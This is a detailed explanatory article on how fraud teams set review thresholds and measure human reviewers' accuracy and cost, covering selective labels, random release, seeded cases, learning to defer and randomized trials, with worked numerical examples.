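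The minimum has to rise on busy days, because the average workload can look manageable even when the workload on many days is not. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* tested its review policy on three public datasets. On one of them, a set of European card payments, people had to review 46% of payments on average, and more than 50% in about two-fifths of the simulated periods.

### Reviewer accuracy by score and amount

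Using a single detection rate for the whole queue can put the threshold in the wrong place, because the right threshold depends on how well reviewers detect fraud in orders with scores near it. The model gives low scores to frauds that resemble ordinary orders, and many of these probably look ordinary to reviewers too.

Suppose an analyst catches 85% of the frauds that score above 10% but only 40% of those that score below it. If two-thirds of the frauds in her queue are in the higher group, her overall detection rate is 70%. That average gives a break-even probability of 5.2% for the headphones. For orders scoring below 10%, the correct detection rate is 40%, which raises the break-even probability to 9.0%. Reviewing orders that score between 5.2% and 9.0% therefore loses money, although the average rate makes it look profitable.

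The false-decline rate should be handled the same way. An analyst's average rate is probably too high near the lower threshold, where honest orders look harmless, and too low near the upper one.

Transaction amounts matter because the formula measures money. If an analyst catches 80% of $100 frauds and 50% of an equal number of $900 frauds, she stops 65% of the frauds but only 53% of their value. Measures by number and by value can differ much more in real transactions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* found in its tests that fraud's share of the value of automatically approved card payments was about three times its share of their number. In a set of Bitcoin transactions, fraud's share of the value was about one twenty-third of its share of the number.

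Dividing the queue by score and amount soon leaves very few frauds in each group. A statistical model of the reviewers can help estimate how well they perform in each group by using the pattern across all groups.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system decides whether it or a person should handle each case. Unlike Chow's rule, the system also estimates the person's chance of being wrong, and it passes a case on only if doing so is likely to improve the decision.

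*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built for fraud teams at Feedzai. One model estimates the probability of fraud. A second estimates, for each case and each analyst, the probability that the analyst will decide correctly. A solver then divides each batch of cases among the analysts and the first model without exceeding anyone's capacity. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, but this one needs just one analyst's decision per case, which is closer to what a fraud team's records contain.

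The paper tests its method on synthetic bank account applications with teams of nine synthetic analysts. In one scenario, declining an honest applicant cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one. For every 100 alerts, mistakes cost as much as 4.79 missed frauds when everybody was declined, 4.58 when the model decided, 4.0 when cases were divided at random among the model and the analysts, and 3.4 with the new method. The paper reports that the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one of the six scenarios, it was not clearly better than random assignment.

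The second model also did worse than chance at ranking decisions by how likely analysts were to get them right in the two scenarios where false declines cost the least. A fraud team should check such a model on new cases before using it to set a threshold.

The three published rules make quite different assumptions:

| | Reviewer's mistakes | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a review | Evidence on reviewers |
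|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonkar | One residual error rate | The same for every kind of error | Fixed | None |
| Yu and colleagues | One accuracy rate for both kinds of case | Misses cost more than false alarms | Fixed | Simulated |
| Alves and colleagues | Vary by case and analyst | Fixed ratio between the two kinds | None, but each analyst has a limit | Synthetic analysts |

None of the three includes a cost for the time an honest customer waits. Alves and colleagues come closest to modeling the differences in skill within a real team, but they leave costs that vary by transaction to future work. A business could use their estimates of individual accuracy in the corrected formula if it has enough cases with known answers.

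### Why each new threshold needs new estimates

Moving the threshold changes which orders analysts see and how many, and this can change how well they perform. Suppose a queue has 1,000 orders, of which 50 are fraudulent. Raising the threshold from 2% to 5.2% might remove 600 orders, including 21 frauds, and leave 400 orders with 29 frauds. Fraud prevalence in the queue would rise from 5% to about 7%, and the workload would fall by 60%. The analyst performance rates used to justify the new threshold were measured on the old queue, so they may not hold for the new one.

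The low-prevalence effect suggests that analysts will miss a smaller share of the fraud in the new queue, and shorter queues should give them more time. But in *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that people made more mistakes on a category when it was common. They asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, but only 62% when they were common. Average accuracy was 75% when the two categories were equally common, and 65% to 66% when one made up 90% of the pictures.

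The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In fraud review, this would mean an analyst declining a harmless order after a long run of approvals. The effect may be weaker among fraud analysts, who know roughly what mix to expect. But a queue with little fraud could plausibly lead to more missed fraud, more false declines or both, and an operator can't work out the new error rates from theory.

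Like the threshold, the method used to choose cases for review can change the mix of cases people see. Pesenti and colleagues also tested three standard methods of learning to defer on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest. When the methods sent 10% of all images to people, they sent 38% to 48% of the images with the condition. The way cases are assigned can also change the mix each analyst sees. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may give its best analyst the hardest cases, which would make her measured performance look worse. They suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases to allow a fair comparison.

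A new average can also be misleading when nobody's performance has changed. If the shop correctly raises its threshold to 9.0%, almost all the frauds left in the queue will be high-scoring. The analyst who catches 85% of high-scoring frauds and 40% of low-scoring ones will then have an average detection rate of nearly 85%. Putting 85% into the formula gives a break-even probability of 4.3%, but a manager who lowered the threshold to that level would bring back the low-scoring orders that she is bad at judging.

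Workload creates another feedback loop, because a busy team has a higher cost per review, which raises the threshold and so reduces the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the threshold that produces the same workload used to calculate it. Their equation can have more than one solution, in which case they choose the one with the lowest cost of reviewer time. A real team could therefore end up either lightly loaded or congested, depending on where it started.

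*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that adjusts its deferral policy as it runs, accounting for the costs of expert review and of cases waiting in the queue. It learns how accurate the automatic answers are only from the cases it sends to experts, once they finish reviewing them. A fraud team that raises its threshold likewise stops learning how its analysts would handle the orders below it. The team can estimate both rates again before each move if it changes the threshold in small steps and keeps sending analysts a random sample of orders from just below it.

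## How can an operator find out what reviewers miss?

To use the corrected rule, a shop needs a detection rate and a false-decline rate. It can't calculate either from its ordinary records, because they don't show whether the orders its analysts declined were fraudulent. The most direct remedy is random release, in which the shop lets a small random share of declined orders go ahead and waits to see which are fraudulent. If that would be illegal or hurt somebody, the shop has to rely on less direct evidence.

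### No outcome for declined orders

Outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gives the example of bail. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether he would have missed his hearing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer refused a loan that an AI system would have approved, there was no repayment record to show which decision was right.

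Payment firms still have this difficulty. Stripe warns in its documentation that the difficulty makes rules that let more payments through harder to evaluate than rules that block payments.

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 orders and declines 1,800 of them. Of the 8,200 it approves, 150 later prove fraudulent. Anywhere from none to all of the declined orders could be fraudulent, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 92%, and the false-decline rate anywhere from 0% to 18%. A manager who counts every decline as a caught fraud would report the best possible value for each rate, 92% detection and no false declines.

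Suppose the shop picks 90 of the 1,800 declined orders at random and ships them, and 18 turn out to be fraudulent. That 20% rate suggests that about 360 of all the declined orders are fraudulent.

| | Every decline counted as fraud | Estimate from 90 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds declined | 1,800 | 360 |
| Honest orders declined | 0 | 1,440 |
| Frauds approved | 150 | 150 |
| Detection rate | 92% | 71% |
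| False-decline rate | 0% | 15% |

With only 90 releases, the true share of fraud among the declines could be about 12% to 28%, allowing for sampling error alone. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 77%. The false-decline rate is much more certain, at 14% to 16%.

Even this rough estimate greatly changes the approve-or-review rule. With the costs used earlier for the $200 headphones, the flattering figures give a break-even probability of 2.4%. The release estimates give 9%, or between 8% and 11% after allowing for sampling error.

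If each released order were for $200, the 18 frauds would cost the shop $3,600. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard, says that merchants spend an average of $128 handling each chargeback, which would add about $2,300. But the shop would make $60 in profit on each of the 72 honest sales that it would otherwise have lost. The test would cost about $1,600 overall, or about $18 for each released order.

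The analyst should make her decision before software chooses which orders to release. If she knew beforehand that an order would ship whatever she decided, she might judge it less carefully.

### What chargebacks get wrong

A release test usually relies on chargebacks to identify fraudulent orders, but chargebacks miss some fraud. A cardholder may never notice a small payment, or the shop may refund her before she contacts her bank. A shop should therefore also count refunds it made because of fraud, and early fraud warnings, in which a card issuer reports a suspect payment before any dispute.

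Unreported fraud doesn't necessarily distort the detection rate. If one fraud in five is never reported, the real totals are about 188 frauds among the approved orders and 450 among the declined ones, and the detection rate is still 71%. The rate would be wrong if cardholders reported fraud in one group more often than in the other. For example, thieves who fool analysts might also be better at keeping payments too small for cardholders to notice, and the true detection rate would then be lower.

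Other chargebacks come from customers who dispute purchases they made themselves, known in the industry as first-party or friendly fraud. *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (Mattei and van Wezel, 2025) reports that it made up 14% of all chargebacks at 18 financial institutions and 21% at merchants. At the financial institutions, that was about a fifth of the chargebacks with a fraud-related reason. *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (Digital Transactions, 2026) gives a much higher share, from a survey of more than 250 merchants by a company that sells chargeback management. These figures depend on firms' judgments about what their customers knew, so some difference is to be expected.

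Some customers dispute their own purchases, either deliberately or by mistake. In a survey reported by Mattei and van Wezel, about 10% of consumers in the UK and the US admitted to disputing a purchase that they couldn't or didn't want to pay for. Another 12% in the US and 8% in the UK said they had disputed their own purchase by mistake. Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the payment was fraudulent, either. Escalent reports that cardholders win nine disputes in ten, and that a fifth of financial institutions don't track how many transactions each account holder disputes.

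If 30 of the 150 frauds among the approved orders were false claims, the detection rate would be 75% instead of 71%. The 90 released orders would hardly be affected, because they include only 72 genuine customers who could make a false claim. A shop should decide whether false claims count as fraud before it sees the results. False claims cost as much as other fraud, but an analyst looking for stolen cards is unlikely to spot a regular customer who will later deny a purchase.

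### Releasing some orders more often than others

By 2018, Stripe was using random release to test the model that blocked payments. Manapat explained the method with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published that May. Stripe may have changed its practice since then, but the arithmetic also applies to declines by human reviewers.

In his first example, a model scores a million payments and blocks the 100,000 that score above 50. The company releases 5% of the blocked payments at random, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so the model has blocked about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

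Manapat recommended releasing many of the blocked payments that score just above the threshold and very few of those at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Using the same probability for every blocked payment would be wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and the company would lose money on it and learn little. Each released payment gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of release. A payment released with a probability of 0.2 has a weight of 5, so it represents itself and four similar payments that stayed blocked.

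He showed how the weights work with a handful of payments. Two scored below 50, so the company always allowed them and each had a weight of 1. One of them was fraudulent. Two released payments scored above 50, a fraudulent one with a weight of 5 and an honest one with a weight of 4. The fraudulent payments had a total weight of 6. The model had flagged 5 of that, so it caught an estimated 83% of fraud. The payments it flagged had a total weight of 9, of which 5 was fraudulent, so 56% of its blocks were correct.

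The company can also use the same records to test a threshold it has never used. If the model had blocked only payments scoring above 62, it would still have caught 83% of the fraud, and every payment it blocked would have been fraudulent. For such calculations, the company has to record each payment's score, its probability of release, the original decision and what happened to the payment.

A fraud team could base the probability of release on how sure its analysts are. Suppose they are unsure about 1,200 of the 1,800 declined orders and sure about the other 600. The shop releases one in 15 of the unsure group and one in 60 of the sure group, or 80 and 10 orders. If 8 of the 80 and 4 of the 10 are fraudulent, the estimated number of frauds is 8 × 15 + 4 × 60 = 360, as before. The shop lets through 12 frauds instead of 18, but the range for the detection rate widens from 58–77% to about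 52–79%. One more fraud among the 10 orders in the sure group would raise the estimated detection rate from 71% to 74%.

Very large weights cause bigger jumps in the estimates. Stripe calculated its results over a rolling 90-day period, and Manapat said that the first attempt gave wildly unstable figures. A single released payment could have a weight of 10,000, so the estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

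Manapat also warned that the calculations require independent events. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and those ten attempts aren't separate evidence. He made one random decision for the whole checkout session, to release or block every attempt in it.

### A second opinion

In blind second review, a second analyst judges a random sample of orders without seeing the first analyst's verdict or notes. This avoids releasing suspected fraud. It shows how often two analysts disagree, but not which one is right.

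Suppose the second analyst has the same error rates as the team in the worked example, but her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If she reviewed all 1,800 declined orders, she would decline about 254 of the 360 frauds and 219 of the 1,440 honest orders, confirming 26% of the declines although only 20% were fraudulent. If she instead tended to make the same mistakes as the first analysts, she might confirm most of the declines, and the shop would conclude that its analysts rarely turned away honest customers.

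A second review is more informative if the second person has better evidence. An ordinary repeat review costs $4 in the earlier example, while a senior analyst who spends 20 minutes phoning the customer and checking records costs $20 at $60 an hour. The shop should spend most of the analyst's time on declined orders, because about 1.8% of the approved orders were fraudulent. A sample of 200 approved orders would therefore include about four frauds, and chargebacks will reveal many of those anyway.

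Once a shop has second reviews, it costs almost nothing to calculate how often analysts agree, but the raw figure can sound better than it is. Two analysts who each declined 18% of orders at random would agree on about 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

If the analysts agree on 88% of orders, kappa is about 0.6, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low value shows that some analysts are making mistakes or that many orders are too ambiguous to judge reliably, but analysts who agree closely may still be wrong.

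*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using consistent human decisions to fill in missing outcomes, but only when there is reason to believe the consistency comes from expertise. Fraud teams should be careful with this. If every analyst declines every order sent to a parcel-forwarding company, their decisions are consistent, but the shop has no approved orders of that kind to show whether the policy is sensible.

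### Seeded cases

Airports use seeded cases to test the people who screen baggage. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat and immediately learns whether the software had inserted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the system, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

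A fraud team can do the same with old orders whose outcomes are known. Fraudulent seeds measure the detection rate and honest ones measure the false-decline rate, and neither puts new money at risk. But the results can mislead if analysts recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of the projected images, and they found visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. An old order might stand out because its product is no longer on sale or the customer's account shows a later chargeback. The shop should therefore save each order's data as it was at the time of the review and change only the dates.

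The result also depends on which frauds are used as seeds. Analysts have already approved every fraud that came back as a chargeback on a reviewed order, so a test made up only of these will probably make the team look worse than it is. Analysts have already declined every fraud found through random release, so a test made up only of those will probably make the team look better than it is. In the worked example, a realistic set of 100 frauds would include about 71 that analysts had declined and 29 that they had approved.

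Suppose the shop adds 200 seeds, half of them fraudulent, to the 10,000 orders. The extra reviews cost $800, and preparing the cases takes additional work. With ten analysts, each sees only about ten seeded frauds, too few to tell whether an analyst's results reflect skill or luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging individuals, and using a large set of images that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find.

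Airports' experience also doesn't prove that the method works well. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, says that the reliability and validity of these data are still poorly researched. In fraud review, an analyst can phone the customer about a real order but shouldn't do so about a seeded one. Unless the shop supplies a realistic answer to that call, the test will measure how well she works with less evidence than usual.

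### Reviewing orders that software approved

An analyst can also review a random sample of automatically approved orders after they have shipped. Her verdicts come too late to change the outcome, so the operator can check all of them against chargebacks, including those on orders she would have declined.

Suppose analysts review 5,000 such orders, of which 50 later prove fraudulent. The analysts would have declined 20 of the frauds and 150 of the 4,950 honest orders, so their detection rate on these orders is 40% and their false-decline rate is 3%. The shop can use these rates to decide whether to extend the review band downward, but they don't apply to the more suspicious orders that analysts normally see.

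The reviews cost $20,000 at $4 each. Sampling mostly from just below the threshold would be cheaper, because it would yield more frauds per review. The analysts should see these orders mixed in with live ones, so that they take equal care with both. If an analyst finds strong evidence of fraud, the shop should record her verdict and then act on it, for example by recalling the parcel.

Audits like these take time that analysts could spend on their normal queue. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* simulated this trade-off on a public dataset of online payments. Its policy let software approve payments only when enough audits showed that doing so was safe. The simulation assumed that each audit result took three days to arrive.

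| Share of payments audited | Share of payments that people had to review, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, the audits provided too little evidence, so more payments stayed with the analysts. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differed for other datasets and delays. The simulation used the datasets' own labels as the audit results, whereas a human auditor would miss some fraud.

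### Statistical estimates without a known truth

An operator can easily estimate the missing outcomes from the model's scores. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) do this for cases whose outcomes haven't arrived yet, weighting each one by the model's calibrated probabilities. If the 1,800 declined orders had an average score of 12%, they would count as 216 frauds, and the estimated detection rate would be 59%.

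Analysts are there to notice things that the model can't. If an analyst declines an order because the buyer couldn't name the product he had ordered, the probability of fraud is higher than the model's score. Even scores that are perfectly calibrated across the whole queue would then underestimate fraud among the orders that analysts decline.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the conditions for an exact estimate. Declined orders must be no more likely to be fraudulent than approved orders with the same recorded details, and every kind of order must have some chance of approval. If the decision-maker has information that isn't in the records, the data can only give a range. Fraud teams can narrow that range by recording what their analysts learn from phone calls and other checks.

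An operator can also infer each analyst's error rates from several analysts' verdicts on the same orders. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with a guess about which orders are fraudulent, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each analyst's detection and false-decline rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate each order's fraud probability, giving more weight to the more accurate analysts, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

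The method needs at least three analysts per order. With three, there are seven unknowns: the share of fraud and two error rates for each analyst. Three approve-or-decline verdicts can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent figures, just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two analysts give only three figures for five unknowns.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that the analysts' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is known. This assumption can fail badly in fraud review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent. Fifty of the frauds are easy to spot, and each analyst catches 90% of them. The other 50 look exactly like honest orders, and each analyst declines 5% of both groups. Each analyst's true detection rate is 47.5%. The method can't distinguish the disguised frauds from honest orders, so with enough data it would estimate 50 frauds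 and a detection rate of 90%.

Having three analysts review each of those 1,000 orders costs $12,000, which is $8,000 more than having one analyst review each order. A manager can still use the results to compare analysts, but needs cases with known outcomes to find the frauds that all three miss.

### When suspected fraud must not be released

A shop that releases a declined card order mostly risks its own money because, as Mattei and van Wezel explain, the card networks generally make merchants bear the loss from fraudulent online purchases. If the order is fraudulent, the real cardholder still has to dispute the payment and replace her card, which is a reason to keep the sample of released orders small.

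A bank that releases a suspicious transfer may be risking a customer's savings, and an instant payment can be impossible to recover. Banks shouldn't expose customers to that risk to measure their reviewers, even if they plan to refund any losses. A shop also shouldn't release an order that the cardholder has said she didn't place, or one for goods that could hurt someone.

Sanctions and court orders may prohibit releasing a payment, and money-laundering rules may require a firm to report a suspicion or wait for permission before releasing it. These duties vary by country and type of business, so a firm should have its lawyers agree a list of exclusions before the test begins.

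The firm can limit its losses on the remaining orders. Manapat suggested thinking of the test as a budget, such as $10,000 a month for fraud that the company knowingly lets through. Limiting the size of each released order also helps, but it leaves the firm with no evidence about larger orders. Suppose 300 of the 1,800 declined orders are too large to release, and 20% of the other 1,500 are fraudulent. The large orders could include anywhere from 0 to 300 frauds, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 67% to 80%, even before sampling error. A monthly budget that runs out on the 20th leaves a similar gap, because no order declined after that date can be released. It is better to choose a release rate low enough for the budget to last the whole month.

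If a firm can't release suspected fraud, it can investigate a random sample of declined orders before making the decision final. Insurers can do the same with claims before paying them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can be misled about what fraud looks like. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk of fraud. If ten car accident claims arrive in a day, the riskiest is the most likely to be investigated, but the others have a chance too.

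Such investigations don't always give a clear answer. Suppose a shop asks the buyers of 90 randomly chosen declined orders to prove their identity. Fifty turn out to be honest, 15 are fraudulent, and 25 never reply. Some of those 25 are probably thieves, and others are honest customers who have bought the item elsewhere. The share of fraud is therefore between 17% and 44%, which gives a detection rate between 67% and 84% before accounting for sampling error. The shop sends no goods to the thieves it identifies, as it would if it released the orders, and it can still ship the 50 honest ones.

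A firm can also compare two groups of analysts without releasing anything. Suppose it randomly assigns 10,000 orders to each group. The strict group declines 1,800 orders and approves 150 frauds, while the lenient group declines 1,000 and approves 250 frauds. Because random assignment gives both groups about the same number of frauds, the lenient group must have stopped about 100 fewer. It also declined 800 fewer orders, so about 700 of those were honest. At $200 per fraud and $60 per honest order declined, the lenient group loses $20,000 more to fraud but saves $42,000 in profit, a net gain of $22,000.

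D'Amour explains the general result from Ben-Michael and colleagues. A randomised trial can measure the difference in performance between two groups of decision-makers even when nobody sees the outcomes of the cases they decline. For an AI system that has only made recommendations, the trial can provide only upper and lower limits on performance, because the system may recommend approving orders that people declined. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train a model on the incomplete records.

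The comparison doesn't show either group's detection rate, so it can't provide the figures needed for the corrected rule. It also assumes that a decision on one order doesn't affect any other order. A thief who is declined in the strict group and tries again in the lenient group would break that assumption, so the firm should assign all orders from the same card, device or address to the same group.

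## How can an operator tell whether review pays for itself?

The most direct test is to approve a random share of the review band without review, then compare the total cost of those orders with the cost of the orders that analysts reviewed. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether review saves money. At the costs used earlier, an analyst who catches 70% of fraud and wrongly declines 5% of honest orders saves the shop $6.85 on a $200 order with a 10% probability of fraud, but loses the shop $3.20 if that probability is 3%.

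Those amounts are net savings per case:

net saving = average cost without review − average cost with review.

If the shop would otherwise approve the order, the corrected rule gives the net saving as

*psL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(*fM* + *D*).

Whether review pays for itself depends on what the operator would do instead. Review can be cheaper than automatic approval and still cost more than declining the order or asking the buyer for extra proof of identity.

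### Why the value of declined orders overstates the saving

A fraud team that reports the value of its declined orders as money saved overstates its savings, because it counts honest orders as fraud, leaves out the cost of the work, and takes credit for fraud that would have failed anyway. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* puts banks' acceptance rate for online card payments at 84%. If a shop reviews orders before it asks the bank, analysts will get credit for stopping some payments that the bank would have refused. Microsoft avoids this by asking the bank first, which also saves the cost of those reviews.

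Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has audited figures for this gap. Its Fraud Prevention System flags suspicious billing for contractors to investigate. *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), certified $454.0 million in "identified" savings for 2014. The inspector general expected the government to recover or avoid paying only $133.2 million of that. The system cost $46.9 million, so the return was $2.84 for each dollar spent, compared with about $9.70 if all identified savings were counted.

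The gap was smaller for claims that contractors reviewed before payment, the closest match to fraud review in a shop. Of the $24.0 million in savings identified on those claims, $14.2 million remained after reductions. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System*, a report by the agency that runs Medicare, explains two of the reductions. Medicare later pays some denied claims on appeal, and when it bars a provider from billing, other providers bill for some of the same services. A shop sees something similar when a declined customer pays with another card.

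The auditors also rejected savings that the system hadn't caused. One contractor had opened a case through its own analysis and then credited $981,000 to the system because a matching alert turned up later.

CMS replied that it would keep basing decisions about expansion mainly on identified savings, because recovery depends on many other processes and the system has benefits that are hard to quantify, such as deterrence. HHS OIG disagreed, because money that nobody recovers or avoids paying isn't a return. Deterrence may well be real, but that justifies measuring it rather than counting money that was never saved. In a later review, HHS OIG found that CMS still relied mainly on identified savings. The choice of measure still matters because CMS is now testing wider use of the system's models in reviews before claims are submitted, according to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their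 role in identifying improper payments* (2026).

### A trial against automatic approval

Suppose the shop wants to know whether to review $200 orders that score between 3% and 5%. Over three months it receives 10,000 of them. Software randomly assigns half to review and half to automatic approval before any analyst sees them. The shop then waits for the chargebacks.

In the automatically approved group, 200 orders turn out to be fraudulent. In the review group, analysts decline 320 orders and approve 120 fraudulent ones. As in the earlier comparison of strict and lenient analysts, both groups should have received about the same amount of fraud, so the analysts must have stopped about 80 fraudulent orders. The other 240 or so orders they declined must have been honest.

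| | Automatic approval | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses at $200 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| Reviews at $4 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Honest orders declined at $60 | $0 | $14,400 |
| Delay to honest customers at $0.50 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Total | $40,000 | $60,800 |
| Average per order | $8.00 | $12.16 |

Review loses $4.16 an order, so the shop should approve orders in this range automatically. Allowing for sampling error, the loss on the 5,000 reviewed orders is between about $12,000 and $30,000. Even if the analysts had turned away no honest customers, the $16,000 of fraud they stopped would not have covered the $20,000 cost of review. A manager who counted declined orders as savings would instead report that review saved $64,000.

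The trial also measured the reviewers' accuracy, without requiring the shop to release any order they had declined. The reviewers caught 40% of the fraud in this range and wrongly declined 5% of the honest orders.

Operators need a separate result for each score range, because analysts may do much better on higher scores. If analysts catch 85% of the fraud among orders scoring around 12%, with the same false-decline rate, reviewing those orders saves $13.32 per order. An average over both ranges would hide the loss on the lower one.

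Payments of different sizes need separate tests for the same reason. In Srivastava and Paul's test, fraud control cost far more than the value of the tiny payments it protected. For much larger payments, the cost levelled off at about 21% of their value, and most of that cost came from missed fraud.

### Limiting the losses in the trial

Automatic approval let through about $16,000 more fraud than review did. The shop still had a net gain, but it couldn't have known beforehand that it would. It can limit the risk by assigning only one order in ten to automatic approval, leaving out very large orders, and setting a maximum loss. If losses reach that maximum, it should stop enrolling orders in both groups, so that the groups still cover the same dates. The exclusions for random release also apply here.

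Every order should stay in the group the software assigned it to. If a backlog forces the shop to approve 300 orders that were assigned to review, those orders still belong in the review group's average. Without them, the average would show only how review performs on quiet days. Orders that customers cancel while waiting for review should also stay in the average.

A limited search found no published field trial that randomly assigned suspected fraud to human review or automatic approval. The closest design comes from lending. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports on 46,937 people who applied to a digital lender in Nigeria. The lender automatically approved half of them whatever their credit score, and approved the rest only if they scored above a threshold. It kept initial loan limits between about $2.75 and $35.75, which limited how much it could lose on each applicant.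 The trial shows that a firm can run such a test on real customers, but it compared automatic approval with a score threshold and did not test human reviewers.

### Comparing review with declining or authentication

Near the top of the review band, the alternative to review is usually to decline the order. The shop can compare the two without a trial, because everything review adds comes from the orders analysts approve, and the shop can observe those outcomes. Suppose analysts review 1,000 orders, half of them fraudulent, and approve 475 honest orders and 150 frauds. Compared with declining all 1,000, review earns $28,500 in profit and loses $30,000 to fraud. The reviews cost $4,000 and the delay to honest customers costs $250, so the shop would be $5,750 better off declining them all.

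Microsoft's system makes the same calculation for each order. Rejecting an order earns nothing. If the shop reviews an order and both the bank and the analyst approve it, the shop earns the margin if the order is honest and loses the cost of the goods if it is fraudulent. The shop pays for the review whatever the outcome. The formula therefore accounts for reviewer mistakes if the shop has estimated the probabilities of these outcomes from real results.

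The trial can include a third group of orders that require extra authentication, such as a code sent to the buyer's phone. This drives some legitimate customers away, as the Microsoft paper warns, and that loss is hard to see. Suppose a code costs $0.10 to send, stops 60% of the fraud, and makes 3% of honest buyers give up. For 5,000 orders in the 3% to 5% range, the total cost is about $25,100, or $5.03 an order, compared with $8.00 for automatic approval and $12.16 for review. These rates are invented, and a shop would have to measure its own.

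### Measuring the cost of work, delay and lost customers

The trial's result is only as accurate as its dollar figures. The shop should record when an order joins the queue, when each person opens it and sets it aside, and when somebody makes the final decision. The time people spend working on the order determines the labour cost, and the time from arrival to final decision is the customer's delay. If an analyst escalates an order, the shop should count the senior colleague's time as part of the same case, because otherwise an analyst who escalates every difficult order will seem fast and inexpensive.

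Microsoft's reviews cost $3 to $20 each on average and delayed the decision by two to six hours. At the one cent a minute used earlier, that delay would cost $1.20 to $3.60 per order, well above the $0.50 in the example.

A shop can estimate what a false decline costs by comparing later profit from the two groups in the trial. This is fairer than comparing declined customers with approved ones, because analysts decline people with new accounts and unusual addresses, who might have bought less anyway. For example, if the shop earns an average of $50.90 over the next year from each customer in the automatic group and $50.00 from each customer in the review group, the difference across 5,000 customers is $4,500. If the 240 false declines caused all of it, each one cost about $19 in later profit.

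The shop should also look for customers who paid with another card right after a decline. If half of the honest customers it declined did so and no chargeback followed, the average loss on the original sale is $30, and a false decline costs about $49 instead of $60. Review of the 3% to 5% range would still lose about $3.60 an order. In practice, customers' spending varies so much that 5,000 people in each group could easily be too few to detect a difference of $0.90, so the shop may have to combine several trials.

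The shop can test the effect of delay separately by having software randomly decide which waiting orders analysts review first. It can then compare cancellations and later purchases between customers with long and short waits. Analysts do the same work on both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wait.

Measuring the cost of one more review requires changing the workload of the whole queue. In randomly chosen hours, the shop can send the team one or two extra orders and record the effect on waiting time, cancellations, overtime and missed fraud across all orders. It should do this at quiet, normal and busy times, because the cost rises steeply as the team nears capacity.

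### When orders share a queue

Assigning individual orders at random understates the cost of congestion, because orders in the trial affect each other. Statisticians call this interference. When the analyst receives 19 orders an hour, each order waits 57 minutes on average. If the trial approves half of them automatically, she receives 9.5 an hour and the average wait falls to under three minutes. The trial would estimate a delay cost of about three cents an order, but the delay cost would be 57 cents an order if she reviewed them all. Even moving one order in ten out of the queue would cut the wait to about 18 minutes. A less hurried analyst may also catch more fraud, so the trial could overstate the detection rate.

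Netflix met a version of this problem when it tested whether limiting video quality would relieve congested networks. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) reports that interference caused an ordinary trial to show no reduction in congestion, even though Netflix had evidence that the limit worked when it applied to nearly everyone. *Operational Dosage* (2024) studies trials in which a limited staff delivers a service, and finds that the shared queue also affects how easily a trial can detect an effect. It treats the numbers of staff and participants as a joint decision.

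In a fraud trial, the threat of review may also protect the automatic group, because thieves don't know which orders will skip review. If the shop stopped reviewing a range altogether and thieves noticed, fraud could rise above the level in the trial.

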